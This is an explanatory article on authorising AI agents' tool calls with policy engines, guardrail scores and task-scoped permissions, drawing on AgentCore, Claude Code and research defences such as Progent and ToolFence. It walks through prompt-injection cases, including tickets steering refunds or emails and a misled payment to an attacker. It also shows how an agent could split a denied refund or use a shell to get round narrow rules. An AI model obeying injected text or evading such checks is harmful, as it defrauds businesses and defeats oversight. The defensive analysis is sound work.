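# Guardrail results and tool scope as inputs to authorisation decisions for AI agents

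## What is decided when an agent asks to use a tool?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The software around the model runs the function and returns the result. Authorisation happens before the function runs and decides whether the call is allowed with those arguments and on behalf of that particular user. Many systems leave this decision to a policy engine, a component outside the model that applies a set of rules to the facts of a request and returns allow or deny.

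A policy input is any fact or estimate that a rule can test. Two inputs matter especially for agents. One is the agent's scope, the set of tools, actions, arguments and resources it may use. The other is the result of a guardrail, which is a classifier, pattern matcher or language model that checks content for prompt injection, harmful material or sensitive data. The idea of scope comes from decades of work on access control. Guardrail results are less familiar in access rules because they are guesses about what a piece of text means.

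The example throughout is an online retailer's support agent. A member of staff signs in and asks the agent to work through customers' tickets. The agent has three tools: `read_ticket` fetches a customer's message, `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount and refunds that amount, and `send_email` sends a message to an address. The tickets make the agent vulnerable because the model reads whatever their writers put in them. That text may be a prompt injection, which tries to make the agent follow someone other than its user. If the attempt works, the retailer may pay a refund it does not owe, or email one customer's details to another.

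### Why the system prompt is not enforcement

The easiest control to add is a sentence such as "never refund more than $500" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. But the model has to interpret that sentence, which reaches it as tokens, just as the ticket does. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that language models do not reliably tell commands from data. The instruction will influence what the model usually proposes, but it blocks nothing. If the model still proposes a $900 refund, because a ticket misled it or it made a mistake, no part of the system checks the amount against the $500 limit.

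AWS concludes that developers should treat the model as an untrusted actor and place the control where software turns the model's output into an action. AWS sells a product that does this, so readers might give its argument a little less weight, but academic work also offers some support. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which adaptive attacks got past defences that relied only on making the model more robust.

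A developer could instead write the limit into the code of `issue_refund`. This does enforce the limit, and it may be enough for a single tool. But AWS warns that such checks become hard to audit when they are scattered across many tools and services. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the policy language in AWS's engine, makes the same case for ordinary applications, arguing that permissions inside program code are hard to write correctly, that an auditor has to read the program to find them, and that changing a rule means changing the program.

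### The path of one call

Suppose the member of staff asks the agent to settle a complaint about order 12345. The model calls `read_ticket`, receives the message and then proposes a refund of $450. AWS put its product on general release in March 2026, as it announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), and there the refund call would take this path:

1. The model writes the call, with the tool's name, the order number and the amount.
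2. The enforcement point, in this case a gateway between the agent and its tools, intercepts the call before the tool receives it.
3. The gateway turns the call into an authorisation request with four parts: principal, action, resource and context.
4. The policy engine tests the request against the rules and returns allow or deny.
5. On allow, the gateway passes the call to the tool and the money moves. On deny, the tool never runs.

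The third step determines what the rules can test. A trace AWS published for a very similar refund tool shows where each part comes from.

| Part of the request | In the refund call | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The signed-in member of staff | The login token |
| Action | `issue_refund` | The tool's name in the call |
| Resource | The gateway | The gateway's own identifier |
| Context | Order 12345, amount 450 | The arguments that the model wrote |

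The gateway also attaches the other claims in the login token, such as the person's role, to the principal as tags. The resource is the gateway, so the order appears only as a number among the arguments. The request does not show whether order 12345 belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket, so a rule cannot test that unless another component looks it up and adds it to the request.

Calls to `read_ticket` and `send_email` take the same path, so handling one complaint may involve three decisions. The check covers only traffic that passes through the gateway, so the rules have no effect on a tool if the agent can reach it by another route.

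### Attribute-based access control

The four-part request comes from attribute-based access control, a method older than language-model agents. The standard reference, published by the US standards institute NIST, is *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014). It describes a system in which a subject asks to perform an operation on an object. The system grants or refuses the request by testing attributes of the subject, attributes of the object and conditions in the environment against a policy. Cedar calls the subject the principal, the operation the action and the object the resource, and its context holds further details of the request.

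Older methods base the decision on one attribute. An access control list uses a person's identity, and role-based access control uses a person's role. Hu and colleagues treat both as special cases of attribute-based access control, which they illustrate with a hospital rule that lets every nurse practitioner in cardiology view the records of heart patients. When a new nurse arrives, the hospital assigns the right attributes without changing the rule. Roles alone work poorly for decisions that depend on several conditions, because administrators end up creating a role for each combination. Whether to allow a refund is such a decision, since it depends on both who is asking and the amount.

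The NIST guide already allows the subject, the entity making a request, to be an autonomous service, though Hu and colleagues add that a computer must perform every operation on behalf of some person or organisation. In the refund call, that person is the member of staff. An injected ticket can change the model's request but not the name on the login token, so a call that a stranger's ticket provoked arrives under the staff member's name and with the staff member's permissions.

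Both NIST and the industry consortium OASIS separate the decision from its enforcement. In version 3.0 of OASIS's policy language, XACML (2013), a policy decision point makes the decision and a policy enforcement point carries it out. Other components supply the attributes and maintain the rules. OASIS keeps this division in the successor it drafted this year, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026). Separating the two allows one set of rules to govern many enforcement points of different kinds. AWS enforces decisions in a gateway. Luo and colleagues enforce them inside the agent's own program, where roughly ten lines of added code send each tool call to a separate server and apply the server's decision. This code is easy to add to an existing agent, but it works only for the tools that the developer has connected to it.

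The separate enforcement point also needs a rule for when it gets no clear answer. An XACML engine can return "Indeterminate", for instance after an error, or "NotApplicable" when no policy covers the request. OASIS defines a deny-biased enforcement point, which gives access only on an explicit permit, and a permit-biased one, which refuses only on an explicit deny. If an error interrupts the check, the deny-biased point blocks the refund, which is usually called failing closed, while the permit-biased point, under the same policy rules, lets it through, which is called failing open.

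### The decision rule

Cedar has two kinds of rule. A permit rule allows the requests that match it. A forbid rule denies the requests that match it and overrides any permit. Let *P* be the set of permit rules that match a request and *F* the set of forbid rules that match it. The engine returns:

allow, if *P* ≠ ∅ and *F* = ∅; deny, in every other case.

A request that matches no rule therefore fails, which is what default deny means. The retailer's policy for refunds could read as follows.

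```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools__issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};

forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools__issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  principal.hasTag("status") &&
  principal.getTag("status") == "trainee"
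};
```

The part in round brackets selects the principal, action and resource, and the `when` clause adds conditions. Cedar's documentation calls the bracketed part the rule's "scope", but an agent's scope is broader and also includes the limit on the amount. A $450 refund by an experienced support employee matches the permit rule and no forbid rule, so the engine allows it. A $900 refund matches neither rule, so the engine denies it by default. If a trainee in the support role requests a $450 refund, both rules match and the engine denies it because the forbid rule takes precedence. The engine also denies a call to `send_email`, since no rule covers it. The retailer must write permit rules for that tool and for `read_ticket` before the agent can do its job.

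Cutler and colleagues used the Lean proof assistant to prove that Cedar's design denies a request unless a permit rule allows it, and that a forbid rule overrides any permit rule. Cedar's engine always finishes, and it gives the same decision for the same request, data and rules, regardless of the order in which it considers the rules. Cedar's documentation says that forbid rules take precedence so that a reader can understand one without knowing which permit rules exist now or will exist later.

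When a rule raises an error, perhaps because it tests an attribute that the request lacks, Cedar skips that rule and decides on the rest. This fails closed if the skipped rule is a permit rule, since one way of gaining access disappears, but it fails open if the skipped rule is a forbid rule and some permit rule matches. The designers considered denying every request on which any rule raised an error. According to Cedar's documentation, they rejected this because a fault in a 101st rule might make an application that ran well with 100 rules start to refuse everything. The engine reports errors alongside its decision, so an enforcement point can be made stricter. Cedar also has a validator that catches most such faults before the rules are used.

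A forbid rule can fail to block a request it was meant to block without raising an error. In the example above, a trainee whose login token has no `status` claim can issue the refund, because the `hasTag` test is false and the rule doesn't apply. OASIS warned of this problem in XACML, using the example of a policy that grants access unless the person is a credit risk. If that attribute doesn't reach the engine, the person gets access. A safer forbid rule would deny the refund unless the token marks the member of staff as trained.

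The engine also applies a rule as written, even if the person who wrote it meant something else. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement as a refund of "$500 or less", but the code beneath it tests for an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would always fail.

### Facts and estimates

A deterministic policy evaluation always gives the same decision for the same inputs, but it does not guarantee that the inputs are correct. OASIS states this dependence in its account of trust between components, where the enforcement point relies on the policy being evaluated correctly, which in turn relies on correct inputs.

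Some inputs are facts that the engine reads from the request, such as the tool's name, the role and the amount. The role comes from the login token, so the model can't invent or alter it. The model supplies the amount, but it still counts as a fact because the engine tests the same figure that the tool will pay. If a misled model writes 900 in that field, the engine will correctly find that 900 exceeds 500.

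Other arguments are only the model's claims. AWS gives the example of a forbid rule against refunds more than 90 days after the order date. It uses the rule to show that the order of rules does not matter, and says the engine will always deny a late refund. But the rule takes the order date from the arguments of the tool call, which the model writes. If the model supplies the wrong date, whether by mistake or because a ticket misled it, the engine compares that date with today's and may allow the call. The rule is dependable only if the date comes from the retailer's order records.

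An injection score is an estimate that a guardrail produces by examining the ticket, for example a number between 0 and 1. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* now describes rules that test such scores, as well as rules that check earlier calls in the session. Hu and colleagues mentioned earlier that a system might attach a measure of confidence to an attribute, reflecting its source, its freshness and how often someone checks it, and might use that measure in the decision. That measure indicates how far to trust another attribute, such as a security clearance. An injection score is itself the uncertain attribute, but the rule compares it with a threshold as if it were exact.

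Suppose the retailer adds a forbid rule for any refund where the score exceeds 0.5. A ticket with a well-disguised injection scores 0.2. The forbid rule does not match and the $450 refund satisfies the permit rule, so the engine allows it. This is a wrong approval, meaning an allowed call that the check should have blocked. Another ticket comes from an honest customer who complains about a fraudulent email and quotes it in full. That ticket scores 0.7, so the engine blocks a refund that the customer is owed, which is a false denial. The engine applied the rules correctly both times, and it would repeat both errors given the same scores. If the detector misses one injected ticket in ten, the forbid rule misses it too, and no proof about Cedar can lower that rate.

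Facts have a different weakness: they can be true but leave out what matters. A $450 refund passes the amount test whether or not the customer deserves it. But if the detector misses an injection, the $500 limit still caps the retailer's loss at $500 per refund call, although these rules don't limit the number of calls.

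## What do limits on tools and actions look like in practice?

The $500 refund limit restricts one argument of one tool. The support agent's full scope also covers which tools appear on the model's list, which of them the agent may call, what it may do with each one, which files and addresses it may reach, and whose permissions it uses. Most of the rules below come from AWS's AgentCore and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In AgentCore, an administrator writes the rules for the gateway. Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, and the developer usually writes the rules. Claude Code's most powerful tool is Bash, a shell that runs whatever command the model writes.

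### The tool list

Before an agent calls any tool, its software fetches a list of tools and puts their names and descriptions in the model's context. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the gateway lists only the tools for which the policy would permit the caller to make at least one possible call. The policy engine determines this by evaluating the rules for that caller without specifying the call's arguments.

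Under the retailer's two refund rules, a warehouse worker's agent gets a tool list without `issue_refund`, because no rule permits that role any refund. A trainee's agent doesn't get the tool either, because the forbid rule blocks every refund a trainee could request. An experienced support employee's agent does get it, but the engine would deny a $900 refund if the agent proposed one.

Showing a model fewer tools reduces the number of bad calls it proposes. AWS goes a little too far when it argues that hiding a tool removes an entire class of risk because the model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists. A model can guess the tool's name or find it in a ticket, and then only the check on the call itself stops it.

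Limiting an agent's tools is useful because models often choose more powerful tools than they need. A benchmark study, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), gave eleven models tasks for which a less powerful tool was enough. Most of them chose a more powerful one in a non-trivial share of cases, and many did so more readily after a narrow tool had failed. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10% of cases. Newer models have since replaced these three and may do better. A developer could instead keep the powerful tool available and label it as risky. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a server attach hints about a tool's effects, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use them.

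AgentCore's policy can limit tools, but the gateway always lets through the documents and ready-made prompts that an MCP server can also offer. If the retailer published customer records as MCP documents, no rule on the gateway would limit who reads them.

### Calls and operations

The simplest limit on calls switches a tool off. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an unconditional forbid rule that names the refund tool, for use when a tool is causing trouble. The same rule without the tool's name shuts down the whole gateway. Another pattern permits a deletion tool only for callers with the admin or manager role.

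Permission to call a tool covers everything the tool can do, so a tool that bundles several operations needs a further limit. One solution is to split it into narrower tools. *Why Cedar Policies Matter for Your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* (Conijn, 2026) describes an expense agent with three approval tools, for amounts up to $50, from $50 to $200, and above $200. A permit rule allows the smallest tool only for amounts under 50, and a forbid rule blocks it from 50 upwards. Requests that no rule permits are denied by default, so the forbid rule matters only if someone later adds a broader permit. Microsoft's July 2026 security advice recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing, with extra approval before an agent deletes data, exports it or changes permissions.

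The other solution is to match the operation inside the call. In Claude Code, the allow rule `Bash(git log *)` covers only the command that shows a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` covers every git command, including those that publish code. Anthropic also documents `mcp__github__get_*`, which allows every tool whose name begins with `get_` on a GitHub server. That rule relies on accurate tool names, because a tool called `get_something` could change data.

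Besides allowing or denying a tool call, Claude Code can ask the user. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. As in Cedar, a narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. A deny rule for `Bash` alone removes the shell from the model's context, whereas one for `Bash(rm *)` leaves the shell available and blocks commands that match the pattern.

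### Argument values

The refund rule in AWS's documentation for AgentCore has the same form as the retailer's permit rule. It covers one refund tool on one gateway, and its main conditions are:

```
principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
context.input.amount < 500
```

One rule allows only John to make refunds, and only for less than $500. The rule has no lower bound, so it also permits an amount of −50. This could cause harm, depending on how the tool handles a negative refund.

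AgentCore uses the descriptions of the tools on the gateway to generate a schema, which lists the fields and types that rules may use. It accepts only rules that fit this schema. AWS's *Schema constraints* describes what a rule can read.

| Part of the request | What a rule can read | What it cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The user's identifier and the login token's claims, such as name and role | Attributes that the retailer defines itself |
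| Action | The tool's name | |
| Resource | The gateway's type and identifier | Orders, customers or tickets |
| Context | The arguments of the call | The retailer's own records |

That page lists the arguments as the only available context, but AWS's *Policy authoring guide* also describes rules that read the current time. Only rules with guardrail conditions can access the tool's output.

In an ordinary Cedar application, a developer could define an order as a type of resource with an owner, then permit refunds only on the customer's own orders. AgentCore does not let a policy define new types, so the retailer should check ownership inside the refund tool, which can look up the order.

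Argument types also limit what a rule can check. Whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and strings with a few permitted values are easy to test. For example, an AWS shipping rule allows only the United States, Canada and Mexico. Free text is harder to test. According to AWS's *Limitations*, Cedar has no regular expressions, a common notation for text patterns, and supports only the `*` wildcard. A rule can test whether a field begins with a certain word, but not whether the body of an email contains another customer's details.

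Listing permitted values is usually safer than listing forbidden ones. Claude Code's deny rule `Agent(model:opus)` is meant to stop the agent from starting a helper agent on a particular model. It matches the short name `opus`, but not the model's full identifier or a call that leaves out the `model` field. A list of permitted values that denies everything else by default blocks spellings nobody thought of.

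### Files, addresses and other destinations

The harm a tool call can do often depends on where it sends or finds its data. Claude Code's `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` permits requests to that host but not to its subdomains. A deny rule such as `Read(./.env)` blocks the file tools from accessing a file that often holds passwords. When a file is a link to another file, an allow rule applies only if both the link and its target match, while a deny rule applies if either one does. A link inside a permitted folder therefore doesn't give access to a forbidden file elsewhere.

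For the support agent, the destination to restrict is the email address. A wildcard rule could limit `send_email` to the retailer's own staff, but the agent has to email customers. A list of customers' addresses would soon become too long, because AgentCore limits each rule to 10 KB, or roughly 300 addresses, and all the rules for a resource to 200 KB in total. Even a complete list would let the agent send one customer's details to another.

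The retailer wants to let the model email whoever wrote the current ticket, and that address changes with every task. It could replace `send_email` with a `reply_to_ticket` tool that takes a ticket number and a message, and looks up the address itself. The model could not then email an arbitrary address, although it could still give the wrong ticket number.

### On whose behalf

Microsoft's July advice describes teams that never decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture of the two. After an incident, their logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised it. Microsoft's guidance for Foundry, its platform for building agents, separates checking whether this agent may call the tool from checking whether the resulting call may reach this user's data. The retailer's gateway does the first check when it looks at the employee's role, but the order system has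 to do the second.

The Foundry guidance, published in October 2026, recommends a dedicated identity for a production agent that needs its own audit trail. An administrator can then revoke that agent's access without affecting other agents. The guidance recommends a user's delegated identity for data that belongs to that user, so the agent gains no access the user lacks. Development agents with the same temporary permissions may share an identity. No production agent should run on a developer's credentials.

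The way a caller signs in to AgentCore affects what a rule can test. Rules can read the caller's role and name if it signs in through OAuth, but can only match its identifier against a pattern if it uses AWS's own identity system.

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives an access token with one or more scopes, which are labels for permissions such as reading a profile or making transfers. The service that holds the data does its own check of the token, so the limit applies even if a call bypasses the gateway. AgentCore can also read the token's scopes as tags and use them in its own rules.

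OAuth scopes are usually too coarse to limit a tool's arguments. *RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell), an extension to OAuth, gives the example of a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant, which a scope can't express. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated calls that used the permitted tool with a different amount or recipient, and every call passed the scope check.

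More detailed scopes don't help much. A bank with ten bands of amounts, 200 recipients and three currencies would need 6,000 scopes to cover every combination. Some amounts also aren't known when the user grants permission. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer a quarter of a bank balance, where the agent has to look up the balance first.

RFC 9396 lets an application ask for permission in a structured request that can specify the amount, currency and payee. The user then consents to one specific payment. Sharma and colleagues object that each call still needs its own permission, which brings back the constant confirmation requests that lead people to approve everything. The format can also grant more access than intended, because a request covers every combination of the actions and data it lists. A request that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and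 "photos" covers all four combinations, so an application that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate entries.

### From requirements to enforceable limits

Microsoft's Foundry guidance begins with a "capability contract", a table that the team fills in before connecting a tool. In its example, an agent that reviews invoices may read an approved invoice from one storage container, under its own identity, but may not list, upload, overwrite or delete files. It may read at most 20 files per run and 5 MB per file. The team must turn every requirement into a role assignment, a restriction in the tool's definition or a run-time check. Microsoft considers a requirement that fits none of these not yet enforceable.

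The same exercise for the support agent shows how much of its scope the gateway can't enforce alone.

| Requirement | Where the retailer can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Only support staff make refunds | Gateway rule on the role |
| No single refund exceeds $500 | Gateway rule on the amount |
| The order belongs to the ticket's author | Code in the refund tool, which looks up the order |
| Email goes only to the ticket's author | A reply tool that looks up the address |
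| The customer deserves the refund | No rule on tools or arguments can test this |

### Combinations of tools

An agent can also do harm by combining calls that each look acceptable. Microsoft's July advice gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, tickets and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent gather data from several systems and combine actions in ways that nobody authorised.

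AgentGuard, a research system by Luo and colleagues, lets a rule cover several calls. Its rules can check the agent's identity, the tool, the arguments, the target address and the session history, and can allow a call, deny it or send it to a person for review. WhitzardAgent's *Quick Deployment*, the project's setup guide, includes a rule for an agent with one tool that retrieves documents and another that emails them. The rule matches when an agent with a trust level below 2 retrieves document 0, which is confidential, and then emails anyone other than the administrator. In the guide's demonstration, the agent sends the document to the administrator, but AgentGuard blocks the attempt to send it to another address.

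The agent may retrieve document 0 and may send email, so neither call alone would justify a denial. But the rule checks only which calls the agent made, not what the email contains. If the agent reads document 0 and then sends a colleague a harmless note, AgentGuard blocks the note. If the agent gets the same confidential text through another tool, the rule doesn't match and the email goes out. AgentGuard shows that developers can write such rules, but Luo and colleagues report no tests of how often the rules stop attacks or obstruct ordinary work.

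### How scope widens

A scope that starts out narrow often grows. Microsoft describes a pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad reading role because it is quick to set up and the task involves only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it adds write access without redesigning the role, and nobody revisits the decision. Temporary permissions also widen scope if they have no expiry date. Microsoft recommends a minimal basic role, with extra permissions that expire when a specific task ends.

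In Claude Code, a user can widen the agent's scope with a single keystroke. When Claude Code requests permission to run a shell command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow rule for all later sessions in the same repository. Permission to edit files, by contrast, ends with the session.

Users also write broad rules themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for the shell. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allow an interpreter (a program that runs code). Anthropic calls the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent in practice, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other commands.

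Anthropic doesn't state whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a shell rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a shell rule gave the agent almost unrestricted use of the shell. If they are shares of users with a shell rule, about a quarter of active users did. In either case, the share was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

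Anthropic published these figures to support changing the default to a mode in which a classifier reviews commands and Claude Code sets aside the broadest allow rules. The figures cover developers who write rules for their own machines and deal with every interruption themselves. The retailer's support staff can't loosen the gateway's rules, so the figures don't apply directly to them. An administrator who gets daily complaints about blocked refunds might still feel the same pressure to loosen those rules.

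### Why a shell defeats a list of narrow tools

Let *R(t)* be everything an agent can do through tool *t* under the current rules. With tools *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the agent can do everything in

*R(t*₁*)* ∪ *R(t*₂*)* ∪ … ∪ *R(t*ₙ*)*.

A stricter rule for one tool prevents an action only if the agent has no other tool that can perform it. A shell can read files, contact websites and run programs, so it can do almost everything the narrower tools do. Anthropic warns that a domain limit on Claude Code's web tool doesn't prevent network access if the agent can also use the shell, because shell commands can reach any address. A deny rule for a password file covers the file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a Python script that opens the file.

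Text patterns are a poor way to restrict shell access, because differently worded commands can run the same program. Anthropic says that patterns that try to limit a command's arguments are fragile, and that a deny rule covers the form of the command the model usually writes but is not a security boundary around the program.

Microsoft's Foundry guidance therefore advises developers not to give an agent tools such as `run_sql`, `call_url` or `execute_command` when it only needs to fetch an invoice, check an order or request a refund. If the support agent had `run_sql` with write access to the order database, it might record a $900 refund there without calling `issue_refund`. A gateway rule could match the query's text against a wildcard pattern, but it couldn't determine what the query would do.

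This advice suits the support agent, whose job fits into a few business operations. It suits a coding agent much less well, since its job is to write and run arbitrary code. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) describe a similar case, a Microsoft agent that runs code and works on live cloud systems. Their team uses narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval, but after a year in production they consider restriction "only half the answer". If a person has to approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system manually. They moved control into the environment where the agent runs, and warn that an agent can bypass any control within its reach. Anthropic likewise recommends a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses available to a command, however the model words it.

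### A narrower refund rule

AWS's tutorial for AgentCore has a refund rule that is convenient for a first test and too broad for real use. With the support agent's tool name, it would read:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools__issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.amount < 1000
};
```

Anyone who can sign in to the gateway can refund up to $999. AWS's policy analysis flags rules that allow every request for an action, but this one denies large refunds and so would not trigger that warning. A narrower version could be:

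```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools__issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  principal.hasTag("status") &&
  principal.getTag("status") == "trained" &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The retailer has to delete the old rule as well, because a narrow permit has no effect while a broader one remains. The new rule requires proof of training, so a missing `status` claim now leads to a denial.

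The rule also blocks legitimate work. A customer who returns a faulty $700 washing machine can no longer get a refund through the agent. A store manager whose token carries the role "manager" loses access, and so does a trained employee whose account lacks the new claim. An overnight job that refunds cancelled orders stops working if it signs in through AWS's identity system, because it has no tags for the rule to check.

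AWS's analysis tool can compare two versions of a policy and report whether the new one permits more. In one of AWS's examples, an extra condition that looked stricter allowed an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule had blocked. The tool can't determine which of the newly blocked refunds were legitimate. To find out, the retailer would need to check the rule against its past refunds.

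A tool that only files a refund request, for a manager to approve or reject, could recover some of the lost work. The washing-machine customer would wait longer but still get the money. Without such a tool, the agent receives an error message when the gateway denies the $700 refund, and the model may then propose separate refunds of $500 and $200. The rule permits both because it tests each call separately and keeps no running total.

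## Can scope be narrowed to the task at hand?

The narrower refund rule applies to everything a trained employee asks the agent to do. Suppose the employee asks it to tell a customer when order 12345 will arrive. The agent needs only `read_ticket` and `send_email`, but the gateway would also permit a $500 refund during the task, and a ticket containing injected instructions could exploit that. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem that a policy written for one task is too narrow for any other, but loosening it to cover every task makes it too broad to block attacks.

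According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), setting permissions for each task has been an ideal since Saltzer and Schroeder described it in 1975, but enterprises settled for role-based permissions because no one could set up a person's access afresh for every job. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when somebody assigns the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity.

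Turning a request into permissions takes some understanding of language, which a policy engine lacks. Researchers therefore let a model interpret the task and leave enforcement to fixed rules. Their designs differ mainly in what the model is allowed to write.

### Progent and the AgentDojo benchmark

Progent is an early design of this kind. A model reads the user's task and writes a policy of allow and forbid rules over tool names and arguments, with default deny. As the agent works, the model proposes changes to the policy. Let *L(P)* be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* takes effect automatically if it allows nothing new, that is, if

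*L(P′)* ⊆ *L(P)*.

A policy that allows additional calls needs approval first. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks whether a policy does this, so a misled model can't give the agent more access without approval.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The list requires posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes adding the Slack tool, which needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits messages to that name, which doesn't need approval. If an injected email then leads the model to propose `send_email`, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can refuse it. But the solver can't determine whether an expansion serves the user, so that judgement is left to the approver. A developer can configure Progent to approve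 every expansion automatically, which would remove the protection.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks in office work, Slack, travel and banking, and 629 security test cases. Each case pairs a user's task with a goal that an attacker pursues by injecting instructions into the agent's data. Software checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met. Both results matter because a system that blocked every call would stop all attacks but complete no tasks. Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining task completion, and 6% of policy updates needed approval.

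### How ToolFence builds and enforces a plan

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, also have a model write the permissions, but they specify where the value of each sensitive argument must come from. The system works as follows:

1. A model reads tool descriptions and schemas that the system's operator controls. It labels each tool's effect, such as reading, communication or payment, and marks the sensitive arguments, such as a recipient.
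2. An isolated model receives the user's request, these labels and the schemas. It sees no emails, web pages or tool results. It writes a typed plan, a list of permissions in a fixed format. Each permission names a tool, its effect, the number of permitted uses and the required source of each sensitive argument.
3. The control software checks the plan against its own records and overwrites the effect labels, so the model can't pass off a payment as a harmless read.
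4. The agent starts work. A monitor that contains no model intercepts each call and compares it with the plan.
5. The monitor runs a call that the plan covers and denies one that breaks it. If the plan has no permission for this kind of call, a separate model reviews whether the user's request needs one.

For a call *c* and a permission *γ*, the monitor lets the call run only if

StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK ∧ BindOK ∧ κ > 0.

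StageOK means the task has reached the step where the plan allows this call. ToolEffectOK is the scope check on the tool and its effect. BindOK, the evidence check, compares the arguments with their required values or sources. κ is the number of uses left. Li and colleagues describe the monitor as a guarded coloured Petri net, a diagram of a workflow in which tokens represent permissions. Running a payment uses up its token, and a tool's output cannot create a new one.

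The main example is a tool called `send_money(recipient, amount)`. A user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay. The plan permits one payment, with the recipient fixed as BillPay and the amount as 100. A misled agent proposes sending $100 to Mallory. The tool and amount are correct, so a list of permitted tools would let the payment through, but the evidence check fails because the recipient differs from the one in the request. Repeating the genuine payment also fails because its budget of one payment has been used.

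The user's request often doesn't specify who should receive a payment. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, the plan lists the file-reading tool as the source of the recipient. The monitor then requires the recipient to appear in that tool's output during the current session, and blocks the payment if the tool has not yet run. This check establishes where the recipient came from, but not whether the file can be trusted, so an attacker who can edit the bill can insert a false account number that passes the check.

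For the support agent, a request to refund $40 on order 12345 would produce a permission for one refund of exactly that amount on that order. Instructions injected through a ticket could not change the order or get a second refund. A request about a delivery date would produce no refund permission.

### What the tests of ToolFence measured

Li and colleagues report that their defence reduced attack success from 21.2% to 0% on AgentDojo, with Qwen3-max as the agent. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 64.3% of tasks, down from 66.3%. Under attack, it completed 62.1%, up from 55.2%, because injections no longer diverted it. In 200 timed runs, the average task took 10.3 seconds instead of 6.3, or 1.63 times as long. CaMeL, an older defence in which a model writes a complete program before reading any outside data, took 12.95 times as long.

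The 0% result on this benchmark is limited evidence of ToolFence's strength. Two of the ten competing defences tested with the same agent also scored 0%, and the attacks came from six general strategies, none of them tailored to ToolFence. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against Qwen3-max with ToolFence, compared with 76.3% without a defence. Li and colleagues replayed attacks that other researchers had developed against a different model, so an attacker working directly against this system might do better.

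Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using Llama 3.3 70B on another benchmark. Without the evidence check on arguments, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, while task completion hardly changed. This is good evidence that narrowing the tools alone leaves a large gap in protection. Without the review of missing permissions, attack success stayed about the same, but task completion under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence. The first plan evidently leaves out many steps the task needs.

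A separate test suggests that the stage and budget checks matter even more. On a set of banking calls, the monitor accepted 84.52% of unauthorised proposals when it checked only the tool and the argument sources. Adding the stage check reduced this to 45.24%, and adding the budget reduced it to 5.95%, without any false denials. But Li and colleagues added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test set themselves, so the size of each improvement depends partly on how many they added and is little evidence of how common these errors are in practice.

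### Typed judgements in MetaPermit

The model in ToolFence writes a plan before work begins. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, instead have a model describe every proposed call by answering five multiple-choice questions, and fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. Suppose an employee asks for a refund on order 12345, and an injected ticket leads the agent to propose a refund on order 67890. A correct description would be:

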